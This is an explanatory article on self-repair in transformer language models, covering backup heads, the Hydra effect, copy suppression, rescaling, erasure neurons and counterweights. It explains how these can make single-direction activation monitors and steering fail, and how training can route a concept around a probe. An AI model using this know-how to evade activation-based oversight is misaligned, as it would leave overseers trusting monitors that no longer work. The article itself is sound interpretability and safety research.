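# Self-repair in language models and the reliability of single-direction activation interventions

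## Activations, directions and the ways to intervene on them

Self-repair occurs when an experimenter disables one part of a language model and later parts change their output, making up for some of the loss. This complicates interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers, because it can make an important part look unimportant. Self-repair also matters for AI safety because several safety methods monitor or adjust a single direction in a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it turns the input text into a prediction of the next word. One such method keeps a chatbot in its normal assistant character by correcting the activations whenever they move too far along a direction that tracks that character. If later parts of the network undo the correction, or if the same information also travels by another path, the method can fail while the quantity it monitors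 still looks normal.

### The residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3). Each layer has an attention part, made of several heads that move information from one token's position to another's, and a feed-forward part, made of neurons that work on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a new one and adds it, so a single update has the form

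h′ = h + F(h),

where h is the vector before the update and F is whatever the attention or feed-forward part computes from it. This running vector, one per token, is the residual stream. After the last layer the model rescales it and multiplies it by a final matrix, which yields a score for every possible next token.

At any layer, the stream is the sum of the embedding and the output of every part so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all information passed between layers goes through it. In the paper's terms, a layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of learned weights, and "writes" to it by multiplying its result by another learned matrix and adding the product. Training can set these matrices to anything, so no coordinate of the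 stream is special. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

A later layer can therefore read any direction that an earlier layer wrote to, and can add to any direction, including the exact negative of what is already there. A single head can read and write fewer dimensions, often 64 or 128 out of thousands. What one layer writes stays in the stream until another cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons mainly do this cancelling. So an intervention on one direction at one layer reaches every later layer, but any of those layers could reverse it.

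John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that a vector added to the residual stream at one layer is still a term in the sum twenty layers later, but the other terms change. Every layer after the intervention recomputes its output from the altered stream through nonlinear functions, and attention also draws on the other tokens. The later stream is therefore not the old stream plus the added vector, or plus some simple function of it. The architecture alone guarantees neither that an intervention carries through nor that it fails to, so one has to measure its effect.

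Some recent models have several parallel streams instead of one. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that mixes the streams at each layer with learned matrices, and notes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, DeepSeek V4-Pro and V4-Flash use four streams. For such models, everything below also requires specifying which stream, or which mixture of streams, is meant.

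### Finding a direction

In this literature, a direction is a unit vector v that researchers take to represent a concept, such as refusal. The projection of an activation h onto v is the inner product h·v, which measures how much of h lies along v.

The most common way to find a direction is to subtract one average activation from another. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, do this for refusal, using 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 that it should answer. They run the model on both sets, record the residual stream at one fixed token position, average each set, and take the difference. Suppose the stream had only two dimensions, and the averages were (4, 5) for the refusal prompts and (1, 1) for the others. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). The refusal average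 has a projection of 6.4 on v, and the other average has a projection of 1.4.

The direction also includes any other differences between the two sets of prompts. If the refused prompts were mostly about chemistry and the harmless ones about cooking, v would be partly a chemistry direction.

### Steering, directional ablation and component ablation

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the stream while the model runs:

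h′ = h + αv.

For h = (3, 1), the projection on v is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Steering with α = 2 gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises the projection by α, to 4.6. A negative α lowers the projection. Activation capping is a related method that changes the activation only when its projection passes a set threshold.

Directional ablation removes the projection altogether:

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

In the example, ablation subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (1.44, −1.08). The projection is now zero, and the part of h perpendicular to v is unchanged. A zero projection doesn't necessarily mean the concept is absent, because the ordinary prompts in the example, which have nothing to do with refusal, averaged 1.4, well above zero. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes the general objection that nothing guarantees the remaining vector lies anywhere meaningful in activation space.

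The choice of layers matters as much as the formula. Joad and colleagues steer at one selected layer but ablate at every layer. Ablating at every layer also removes anything that later layers put back along v. If the intervention is at only one or a few layers, the other layers can still write along v.

Component ablation instead replaces the entire output of one component, such as an attention head, whichever directions that output covers. Li and Janson (2024) describe the usual replacements in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Zero ablation substitutes the zero vector, mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of texts, and resample ablation substitutes its output on another text drawn at random. Suppose the stream (3, 1) is the sum of an embedding (1, 0), a feed-forward output (0, −1) and a head's output (2, 2), which is written last. Suppose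 also that the head's average output is (1, 1) and its output on the randomly drawn text is (0, 3).

| What happens to the head | Its output | Stream afterwards | Projection on v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | (2, 2) | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
| Mean ablation | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
| Resample ablation | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | 2.2 |

Even zero-ablating the head does not bring the projection onto v to zero, because the embedding and the feed-forward part also write along v. Directional ablation removes every component's contribution along v but leaves the rest of the head's output intact. Results from one method therefore do not carry over to the other, and much confusion about self-repair comes from treating them as the same experiment.

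The three replacements also give different results, and none is neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value to the model. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage that any replacement can do. It can delete information that later layers needed, or it can "spoof" those layers by feeding in a value that belongs to a different input or that conflicts with the rest of the stream in a way that never occurred in training. A drop in performance after an ablation may come from either. Li and Janson propose substituting the constant that does the least harm on average, reasoning that any further harm from another replacement comes from spoofing alone.

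### Reading a concept and changing it

A linear probe computes a score w·h + b from the activation h and classifies a concept as present when the score passes a threshold. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples, often by logistic regression, without changing the model's own weights. A monitor that checks a chatbot's character from its activations is usually a form of linear probe.

The vector w looks like a direction, and people often reuse it as one. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain why that can go wrong. The difference of averages, Δμ, ignores how widely the activations scatter within each group. A good probe has to take the scatter into account, because a direction along which each group spreads widely separates the groups poorly. The best linear separator in this sense, the Fisher discriminant, is

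w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ,

where Σ is the covariance within the groups. Return to the example, where Δμ = (3, 4), and let the activations in each group vary independently along the two axes, with variance 1 on the first and 4 on the second. Then w is proportional to (3, 4/4) = (3, 1), which lies about 35 degrees away from v. Scored along w, the two groups' centres are 3.6 standard deviations apart; scored along v, only 2.9.

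So w is the better detector, but it is an odd vector to add to the stream. Real activations with and without the concept differ in the proportion 3 to 4, while adding a multiple of w moves them in the proportion 3 to 1. This does not prove that steering along v works better in a given model, because that depends on what later layers do with the change, but it does show that detection and steering have different targets. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) gives an example, contrasting a vector that detects what a text is about without making the model write the word for it with another that makes the model write the word but detects the topic only weakly.

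A second gap is between what a model encodes and what it uses. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that screens résumés. Its activations may encode the applicant's gender clearly enough for a probe to read, even though its score does not depend on gender. A successful probe is evidence that the model encodes gender, but not that gender affects the score.

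### What "routing around" could mean

After someone intervenes on a direction, the model may still behave much as before, or a probe may still detect the concept. Several different causes can make it look as though the model has compensated for the intervention. The following sections discuss them separately because evidence for one is not evidence for another.

Compensation can happen within a single forward pass, the run through the layers that produces one token. The weights and text stay the same, and only the outputs of later components change. After a component ablation, this is self-repair in the strict sense. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures it by comparing the drop in the next token's score with the drop that the ablated component's own contribution would predict. After a directional ablation, the corresponding event is rewriting.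 In the example, ablation left (1.44, −1.08). If the next layer now adds (1.2, 1.6), the projection on v returns to 2. Compensation may not be a reaction to the ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that some later components oppose the earlier one all along, so removing it merely releases them.

A model can also recover from steering over the course of an answer. It writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Steering may take full effect on the first sentences and pull them off topic, but the model then breaks off and starts again while the steering is still on. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) call this endogenous steering resistance in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. It can happen without any later layer cancelling the added vector in a single pass. Because the recovery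 happens over many tokens, a test of a single token would miss it.

Training changes the weights themselves. If a penalty discourages a model from using a concept along v, but the concept still helps with the task, training may lower the error by settling on weights that carry the concept along another direction or in a form that no linear probe can read. Fel and colleagues call this circumvention. They prefer the word to "obfuscation" because it implies no intent to conceal, since "the gradient merely routes signal around the constraint". A probe fitted before training can then stop registering the concept while the model still uses it, and detecting this requires fitting a new probe to the new activations.

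In the remaining case, the model only appears to route around the ablation. The information was never confined to the chosen direction, so nothing had to respond when that direction was removed. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no quantity y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first coordinate. Ablating that coordinate leaves (0, y), which makes the old probe useless, but a refitted probe can read y from the second coordinate without loss. If the later layers also use the second coordinate, behaviour does not change, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the model has repaired itself. If they use the first, performance collapses, and the observer might wrongly conclude that the information is gone. This case can be identified because the refitted probe succeeds at the layer of the intervention, before any later layer has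 run or the model has written another token, and with no change to the model's weights.

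## What happens when a component is removed

### Backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) reported the first clear case of self-repair in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They were studying how GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. They measured performance by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's logit, where logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

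They traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads. Three "name movers" perform the last step by attending to the name that occurs only once and copying it to the output. Two "negative name movers" attend to the same name but lower its logit.

Wang and colleagues ablated all three known name movers at once to look for others they had overlooked. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the identity of the name but keeps the grammar. The gap between the two names' logits fell by only 5%, though they had expected it to collapse. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, now supplied the answer. In the intact model, four of these already looked much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the wrong name.

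In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same heads perform the repair. On their prompts, ablating the three name movers reduced the gap from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then ablated the name movers again while holding the backup heads to their outputs in the intact model. The gap fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backup heads helps preserve the answer. This drop is only about half of the 1.11 rise in their contribution, which suggests that other components made up the rest.

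The backup heads also respond to the loss of these particular name movers, not just to damage in general. Gong and colleagues ranked every head by how much its importance grew after the ablation. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. When they removed other sets of three heads, matched for depth and damage, the figure was 40%, slightly worse than chance.

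### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it may have contributed to it in GPT-2.

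Their test used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they applied resample ablation to one whole attention or feed-forward layer at a time, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. They compared two measures of the layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top-ranked token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of whatever they took from it.

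The researchers then looked for the later layers that had changed. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, the contribution of attention layer 20 grew while those of the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They also found that late feed-forward layers, which normally push the top token's logit down, pushed it down less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, where both changes were strongest, together they restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer with a direct effect of 1 would lower the logit by only about 0.3.

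Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. This percentage does not measure how much of the lost effect was restored. Nearly all of the compensation at that depth came from the feed-forward layers.

McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show why the two changes are different things. Let a component contribute x, which in the intact network equals some input u, and let a later component add f, so that the output is

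y = x + f.

Suppose a component's output x is u = 3 when intact and 0 when ablated. In erasure, the later component always adds −x, so the final output is 3 − 3 = 0 before the ablation and 0 + 0 = 0 after it. In replacement, the later component adds nothing while x is intact and adds u when x is missing, so the final output is 3 + 0 = 3 before the ablation and 0 + 3 = 3 after it. An experimenter who records only the effect of the ablation can't distinguish the two cases, because that effect is zero in both, even though the component's contribution never reaches the final output in erasure and always does in replacement.

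### Copy suppression

GPT-2 Small contains both. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of the two negative name movers does on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. For instance, given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again, and the head lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. Ablating everything the head does except this behaviour kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

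Repair follows from this without any extra mechanism. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary", so the negative heads suppress "Mary". Removing the name movers weakens that prediction, so the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit gap rose. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise.

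The backup heads attend more to a name once the name movers stop copying it. Since they raise the logit of whatever they attend to, they then raise that name's logit more.

Copy suppression is also useful in an intact model. McDougall and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small is normally overconfident, and that removing the direct effect of this one suppressing head makes it underconfident. At least part of the repair therefore comes from a component that the model uses even when nothing has been removed.

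### Single heads on ordinary text

All the earlier evidence came from narrow sets of prompts, and the Hydra experiments removed entire layers, which is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda tested whether models also compensate for the loss of a single attention head on text like their training data. They studied three sizes of Pythia (an open family of research models), GPT-2 Small and Medium, and Llama-7B, using up to a million tokens per model.

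Their measure starts from the direct effect. If c is one component's output and w is the vector that converts the final stream into the logit of the correct next token, with the model's last rescaling step held fixed, the component's direct effect is

DE = w·c.

They then apply resample ablation to a head and run the rest of the model again. If no later component depended on the head, the logit would change by exactly as much as the head's direct effect did. Any difference is self-repair:

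self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

A head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit has a ΔDE of about −0.5 when removed, because its replacement output comes from unrelated text and has almost no direct effect on that logit. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair is negative if removing a helpful head lowers the logit by more than the head's direct effect. Later components then perform worse without the head, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage.

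Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens. The researchers therefore focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair on these tokens, but it was usually partial, so removing the head still did some harm.

The amount of self-repair varied widely around the average. The same head could be almost fully repaired on one token and hardly at all on the next. Sometimes repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the right token more strongly without the head than with it. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the direct effect did not clearly predict the result of ablation. McGrath and colleagues had seen similar irregularity when ablating layers. Rushing and Nanda had hoped to get cleaner results by removing a single head, but they did not, and they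 concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

Partial repair is tolerable when an experimenter ablates parts of a model to list the ones involved in a task. A few heads are usually far more important to a task than the rest, so a head that loses half its apparent importance to repair will generally still stand out. Partial repair is a bigger problem when the aim is to measure how much a part contributes or to show that a part is irrelevant.

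### Repair by rescaling

Some of the repaired heads were in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In Pythia, the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer process the same input in parallel, so no later component can respond when a last-layer head is removed. Only the final normalisation can still compensate. It divides the residual stream by a factor S, proportional to the stream's length, before the model computes the logits. Interpretability researchers often ignore this step or treat S as fixed.

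Suppose ablating a head changes the final stream from r to r + Δc, and the normalisation factor from S to S′. Every direct effect was computed with the old factor S, so the new logit is the old sum, plus the head's change, rescaled by S/S′:

new logit = (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE).

Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE.

If the ablation shortens the stream, S′ is smaller than S and the ratio S/S′ is above 1. With a ratio of 1.02, an original logit of 15 and a ΔDE of −0.5, the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so 0.29 is repaired even though no later component changed its output.

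This kind of repair depends mainly on what remains in the stream and hardly at all on how much the head contributed. With the same logit and the same ratio, three heads of different importance would give these results:

| Head's direct effect | Change expected without repair | Actual change | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.21 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.10 | 0.30 |

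In the last row, removing a helpful head raises the model's logit for the right token, so rescaling alone can produce the excess repair seen in the data. Removing different heads in a real model would shorten the residual stream by different ratios, but the ratio need not follow the head's direct effect.

On tokens where a head strongly supports the right answer, other components usually support it too, so their outputs point partly the same way. Removing the head therefore shortens the stream, and a replacement output from unrelated text is unlikely to point in that direction. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it mattered most, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. This is one reason Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation. They also suggest holding S fixed during the experiment.

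They estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The figure is rough because some of the per-token percentages were too extreme to average, so they set those below 0 to 0 and those above 100 to 100. They note that the result could partly mean that rescaling repairs more than the whole direct effect in 30% of cases.

Rescaling also affects behaviour less than you would expect from a single token's logit. It multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so by itself it can change the gaps between tokens but not which token ranks first. A ratio of 1.02 widens a gap of 10 logits by 0.2, and would widen the average gap between Mary and John by only about 0.07.

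Rescaling does not explain the backup heads either. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance, while other heads lost most of theirs. Ahmad and colleagues attributed even less of the self-repair to rescaling in their experiments, at 4.5% or less, but they replaced a neuron's signal with its opposite instead of deleting it. That replacement does not necessarily shorten the residual stream, so their figure does not contradict the estimate for ablations.

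Attention can produce a similar passive effect. A head divides its attention among earlier tokens in shares that add up to one, so whatever one token loses, others gain. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three tokens that carry the values 1, 1 and 0 and receive attention of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The head's output is 1. If an experimenter ablates the score that directs attention to the first token, that token's share moves to the second, which carries the same value, and the output is still 1. The output drops to 0 only when the experimenter ablates both scores and attention moves to the third token. An earlier component that helped set one of those scores would therefore look unimportant, simply because the head redistributed its attention.

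### Erasure neurons

Rescaling leaves much of the repair unexplained, so Rushing and Nanda looked for the rest in the feed-forward layers, where McGrath and colleagues had found erasure. Suppose an early head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7x. The head's direct effect is x, but its net effect is 0.3x. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3x and the measured self-repair is 0.7x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

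To find such neurons, they ablated a head just before the last feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. They selected the tokens where that layer repaired the most and picked the neuron that contributed most to the repair on each one. In most cases, this neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually raised the logit, so looking only at whole layers would have hidden the neuron's effect.

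A few neurons can account for a lot of repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron in the layer restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens tested. That figure is high partly because the neuron was selected as the most active of 11,008. About 40% of the neurons in the layer changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out, and the top few could add up to more than the total repair because others had the opposite effect.

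The neurons that carry out the repair also differ from one text to the next. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens. Switching off a fixed handful of neurons would therefore not prevent this repair.

Opposition between components is common even in models that nobody has ablated, whether or not Ahmad and colleagues are right that all self-repair is the release of such opposition. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. If layers only added new information, these vectors would be roughly perpendicular or would point partly the same way. In five of seven families of open models, the vectors from neighbouring layers instead tended to point partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine of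 about −0.2. Two random vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions would almost never have a cosine as low as −0.1.

When the researchers doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed that output, the next layer often produced output pointing partly in the same direction, which looks like self-repair. They warn that such a large change puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the effect seen after removal may have a separate cause.

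The correction between neighbouring layers was absent in GPT-2, which has backup heads and copy suppression. This correction therefore can't be the general source of self-repair, although it may contribute in newer models.

### Why models would repair themselves

A language model never loses an attention head in normal use, so it is surprising that training produces components that can compensate for a missing one. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss.

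Rushing and Nanda favour the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the stream holds a rough guess at the next token, and many layers each reduce the error in that guess rather than carrying out specialised steps in one long procedure. Suppose an early component writes a signal that a name is needed, and several later heads can supply one. The first of these heads supplies the name and writes a second signal that this has been done, so the others contribute little. If an experimenter ablates that head, the first signal is still in the stream but the second is missing, so the next capable head supplies the name without anything in the model having to detect the damage.

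Several observations fit this account:

- The backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text, so they are not purely spare parts.
- They also start moving names if an experimenter gives them the stream as it was when it reached the name movers.
- One head in GPT-2 Medium contributes less when the experimenter adds its own output to its input, and the drop grows with the amount added. This is what one would expect if the output also signals that the job is done.

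But other heads contribute more when they receive their own output, and the hypothesis does not fit tasks that need several steps in a fixed order. In the name task, for example, one set of heads must identify the repeated name before the name movers can avoid it. Rushing and Nanda also informally observed no repair of induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. Gong and colleagues later measured repair after removing several kinds of head, including induction heads. Their ranking of likely replacements matched the measured repair slightly better than chance, with an average rank correlation of 0.12. This makes a complete absence of repair less likely, but we can't infer much about the size of the repair from such a weak correlation.

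Patrawala and colleagues propose a related explanation for the correction between neighbouring layers, in which one layer writes several candidate meanings and the next, which can draw on more of the surrounding text, removes those that don't fit. In the number 1,808,202, for example, the final "202" might at first bring up hundreds, thousands and millions. The researchers did not test this idea directly, but it is consistent with their finding that corrections are more frequent on numbers and punctuation than on ordinary words, and increase as the text gets longer. In the models whose training they could follow, the pattern was absent at the start and grew during pretraining, so models learn it.

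### From components to directions

The experiments on backup heads, the Hydra effect and ordinary text all replaced the outputs of whole heads or layers. A safety method that steers or ablates a direction leaves every component in place and changes one dimension of the residual stream. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the Hydra effect occurs for features inside the model as well as for the logit of the top token. Rushing and Nanda measured only direct effects. A direction for refusal or for a model's character probably works mostly through later components, since it affects whole answers and not just the score of one word, so their measure would miss any repair of that influence.

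A further experiment by McDougall and colleagues comes closest to testing a single direction. The name movers write along the direction that raises the logit of the correct name, which is the most obvious direction for the backup heads to respond to. The researchers removed only that direction from what the later heads received from the name movers. Most of the backup heads hardly changed, so the rest of the name movers' output must be mainly what controls them. In this circuit, removing that direction did not trigger the compensation that removing the heads did.

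Repair by rescaling should also occur under directional ablation, because it depends only on the length of the residual stream. If the cosine between the stream and the ablated direction is c, ablation multiplies the stream's length by √(1 − c²). With c = 0.2, the length falls by 2%, which gives the ratio of 1.02 used above.

For the active mechanisms, the effect of a removal probably depends on the direction removed. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer responds to small changes in its input along different directions. Where two layers opposed each other, they examined the 50 directions along which the previous layer had written most strongly, which together accounted for only about 15% of the variance in its output. The directions fell into two groups. Along many of them, the layer's response was close to −1 times the change, so it cancelled additions. By the same arithmetic,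 it would also restore what was removed, so if 2 were subtracted from the projection, the next layer would add 2. Along the others, the response was about +0.5 times the change, which would make a removal larger. The directions were selected for their role in the exchange between the two layers, not because they represented a concept such as refusal.

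## Whether repair is a response or a standing opposition

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that the later components involved in self-repair already counteract the earlier component in the normal model, and that ablation only removes what they were counteracting. They call these later components counterweights. On this account, backup heads and the Hydra effect only look like reactions in which other components start doing the work of the one an experimenter removed. The erasure neurons that Rushing and Nanda found already fit the description of a counterweight. The new claim is that self-repair in general works this way, whereas Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation unlikely.

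An ordinary ablation can't settle the question because it compares only two states. Suppose a later neuron contributes −0.3 to the right answer before the ablation and +0.2 after it. The neuron may have switched on once the earlier signal fell below some level, or its contribution may have risen steadily as the signal weakened. To tell which happened, an experimenter has to remove the signal gradually.

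### The dose axis

Ahmad and colleagues use pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. They call the earlier component that they disturb the core. Suppose the core is a neuron with an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint, 4, carries no information about which statement the model has read, so the signal is the distance from the midpoint. If a is the normal activation on a prompt and m is the midpoint, the dose λ sets the activation to

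a(λ) = m + λ(a − m).

At λ = +1 the neuron is in its normal state, at 0 its signal is gone, and at −1 it takes the value that belongs to the other prompt, so the signal is inverted. For the true statement, these activations are 6, 4 and 2. Rearranging the formula gives the dose that results from substituting any value v:

λ = (v − m)/(a − m).

The usual ablations are therefore all doses, but the experimenter does not choose them. In the example, if the neuron's average over some reference set is 5, they come out as follows:

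| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Mean ablation | 5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Resample ablation, from a true statement | 6 | +1 | −1 |
| Resample ablation, from a false statement | 2 | −1 | +1 |

None of these removes the signal, and zero ablation doubles it on the false statement. In real models, mean ablation over a balanced set of prompts gives an average dose near zero, but pairs whose two activations are almost equal can receive large doses, up to 5.1 in these experiments. When Ahmad and colleagues calculated the effect of mean-ablating two name movers in GPT-2 Small, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of pairs for one head and 8% for the other.

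### A law with two parameters

To measure what a later component does at a given dose, they set the core to that dose and then replace the later component's activation with the value it takes on the partner prompt with the core at the same dose. The drop this replacement causes in the right answer's lead over the wrong one is the component's contribution, E. A negative E means the component was reducing that lead.

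Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) explain in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that replacing one component at a time generally cannot show whether changing an earlier head would change a later head's effect, because the experiment never reaches the states where the two possibilities differ clearly. They recorded 185 runs on three models, each with a pair of attention layers. In 171 of the runs, the interaction they expected between the two layers was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they replaced both outputs as when they replaced one.

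Ahmad and colleagues propose that the contribution follows a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the core and γ is the strength of the coupling to it. A counterweight has a negative γ. A component with a positive γ is a relay, because it passes the core's signal on.

A hypothetical counterweight with own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5 contributes −0.3 in the normal model (λ = 1), 0.2 when the signal is removed (λ = 0) and 0.7 when it is inverted (λ = −1). Someone who compares only the first two states would see a rise of 0.5 and report self-repair, even though γ never changed. A neuron that switches on only when the signal is nearly gone could produce the same first two values. At λ = 0.5, however, that neuron would still contribute −0.3, while the counterweight would contribute −0.05.

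A straight line is what one would expect if the later neuron responded linearly. Let its activation be s + βa, where a is the core's activation and s is everything that arrives by other routes, and let each unit of activation add w to the right answer's lead. Replacing this activation with its value on the partner prompt, s′ + βa′, takes away

E = w(s − s′) + wβ(a − a′).

At dose λ, the gap a − a′ is λg, where g is its normal size. So own is w(s − s′), and γ is wβg. The coupling is negative when the path through the later neuron reverses the sign of the core's signal to the output, partly cancelling the core's direct contribution. Real neurons are not linear, so whether the law holds is an empirical question.

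### True and false statements

The main experiments used four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model read a statement and answered whether it was true or false. Ahmad and colleagues made each false statement by replacing the attribute in a true one with a wrong attribute of the same type. For each model, they kept only the pairs where it answered correctly for both statements, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

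The core was a single neuron in Llama and a pair of neurons in each of the other models. Inverting the core's signal reduced the right answer's lead by 53% to 57%. Inversion changes the signal twice as much as removal does, so if the effect is proportional, removing the signal would reduce the lead by about half as much. That is still a large effect for one or two neurons out of hundreds of thousands.

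The researchers chose the later components from the weights alone, before trying any dose. They looked for neurons, and for directions in the outputs of heads and feed-forward layers, that raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven of the other 13 had slopes close to zero, and six narrowly missed the threshold.

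They tested the lines by fitting them at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then measuring the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5. The share of variance that the lines explained at the new doses ranged from 65% in Mistral to 91% in Llama. The median error was 9% of a component's range.

The same counterweights appeared in the base models, before instruction tuning, so pretraining produces them. Their importance varied greatly:

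- In Gemma, a neuron that promotes the word "wrong" went from −2.1 in the normal model to +1.1 at full inversion, adding up the true and false statements. At that dose it restored 17% of the lost lead on true statements and 25% on false ones.
- Qwen's strongest counterweight went from −5.7 to −1.0. It still opposed the right answer, only less, and began to help only when the researchers pushed the core beyond full inversion.
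- The most responsive one in Llama went from −0.10 to +0.04, while inverting the core cost that model 4.1 logits. It behaves as the law predicts but repairs almost nothing.

The weights partly predict the strength of the coupling. For each later component, Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector that the core writes with the vectors that the component reads, using random readers in the same layer as a baseline. Components with better alignment tended to have larger couplings, with rank correlations from 0.55 in Llama to 0.82 in Gemma. Alignment roughly predicts which components will respond most, but not the size or sign of the response. It also predicts how much each component matters in the normal model about equally well, so it may not reflect γ in particular.

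### The name circuit

All of those components came from the researchers' own list. For an independent test, they went back to the name circuit in GPT-2 Small, using two of the name movers as the core and 300 pairs of sentences with the names swapped. Ten heads in the published circuit come late enough to respond. Seven of these followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head had the strongest coupling, at −0.89, seven times the next largest.

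Two of the three remaining heads did not measurably respond. The third, the other negative name mover, responded nonlinearly. It receives much of the core's signal through the copy-suppression head, which was free to change. When the researchers set that head to the same dose as the core, the R² of the third head's linear fit rose from 0.41 to 0.97.

The test covers only ten heads, and its results depend heavily on the measurement in the normal model. Without that measurement, two heads that had passed fail, and one head that the core cannot influence passes.

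### How good is the line?

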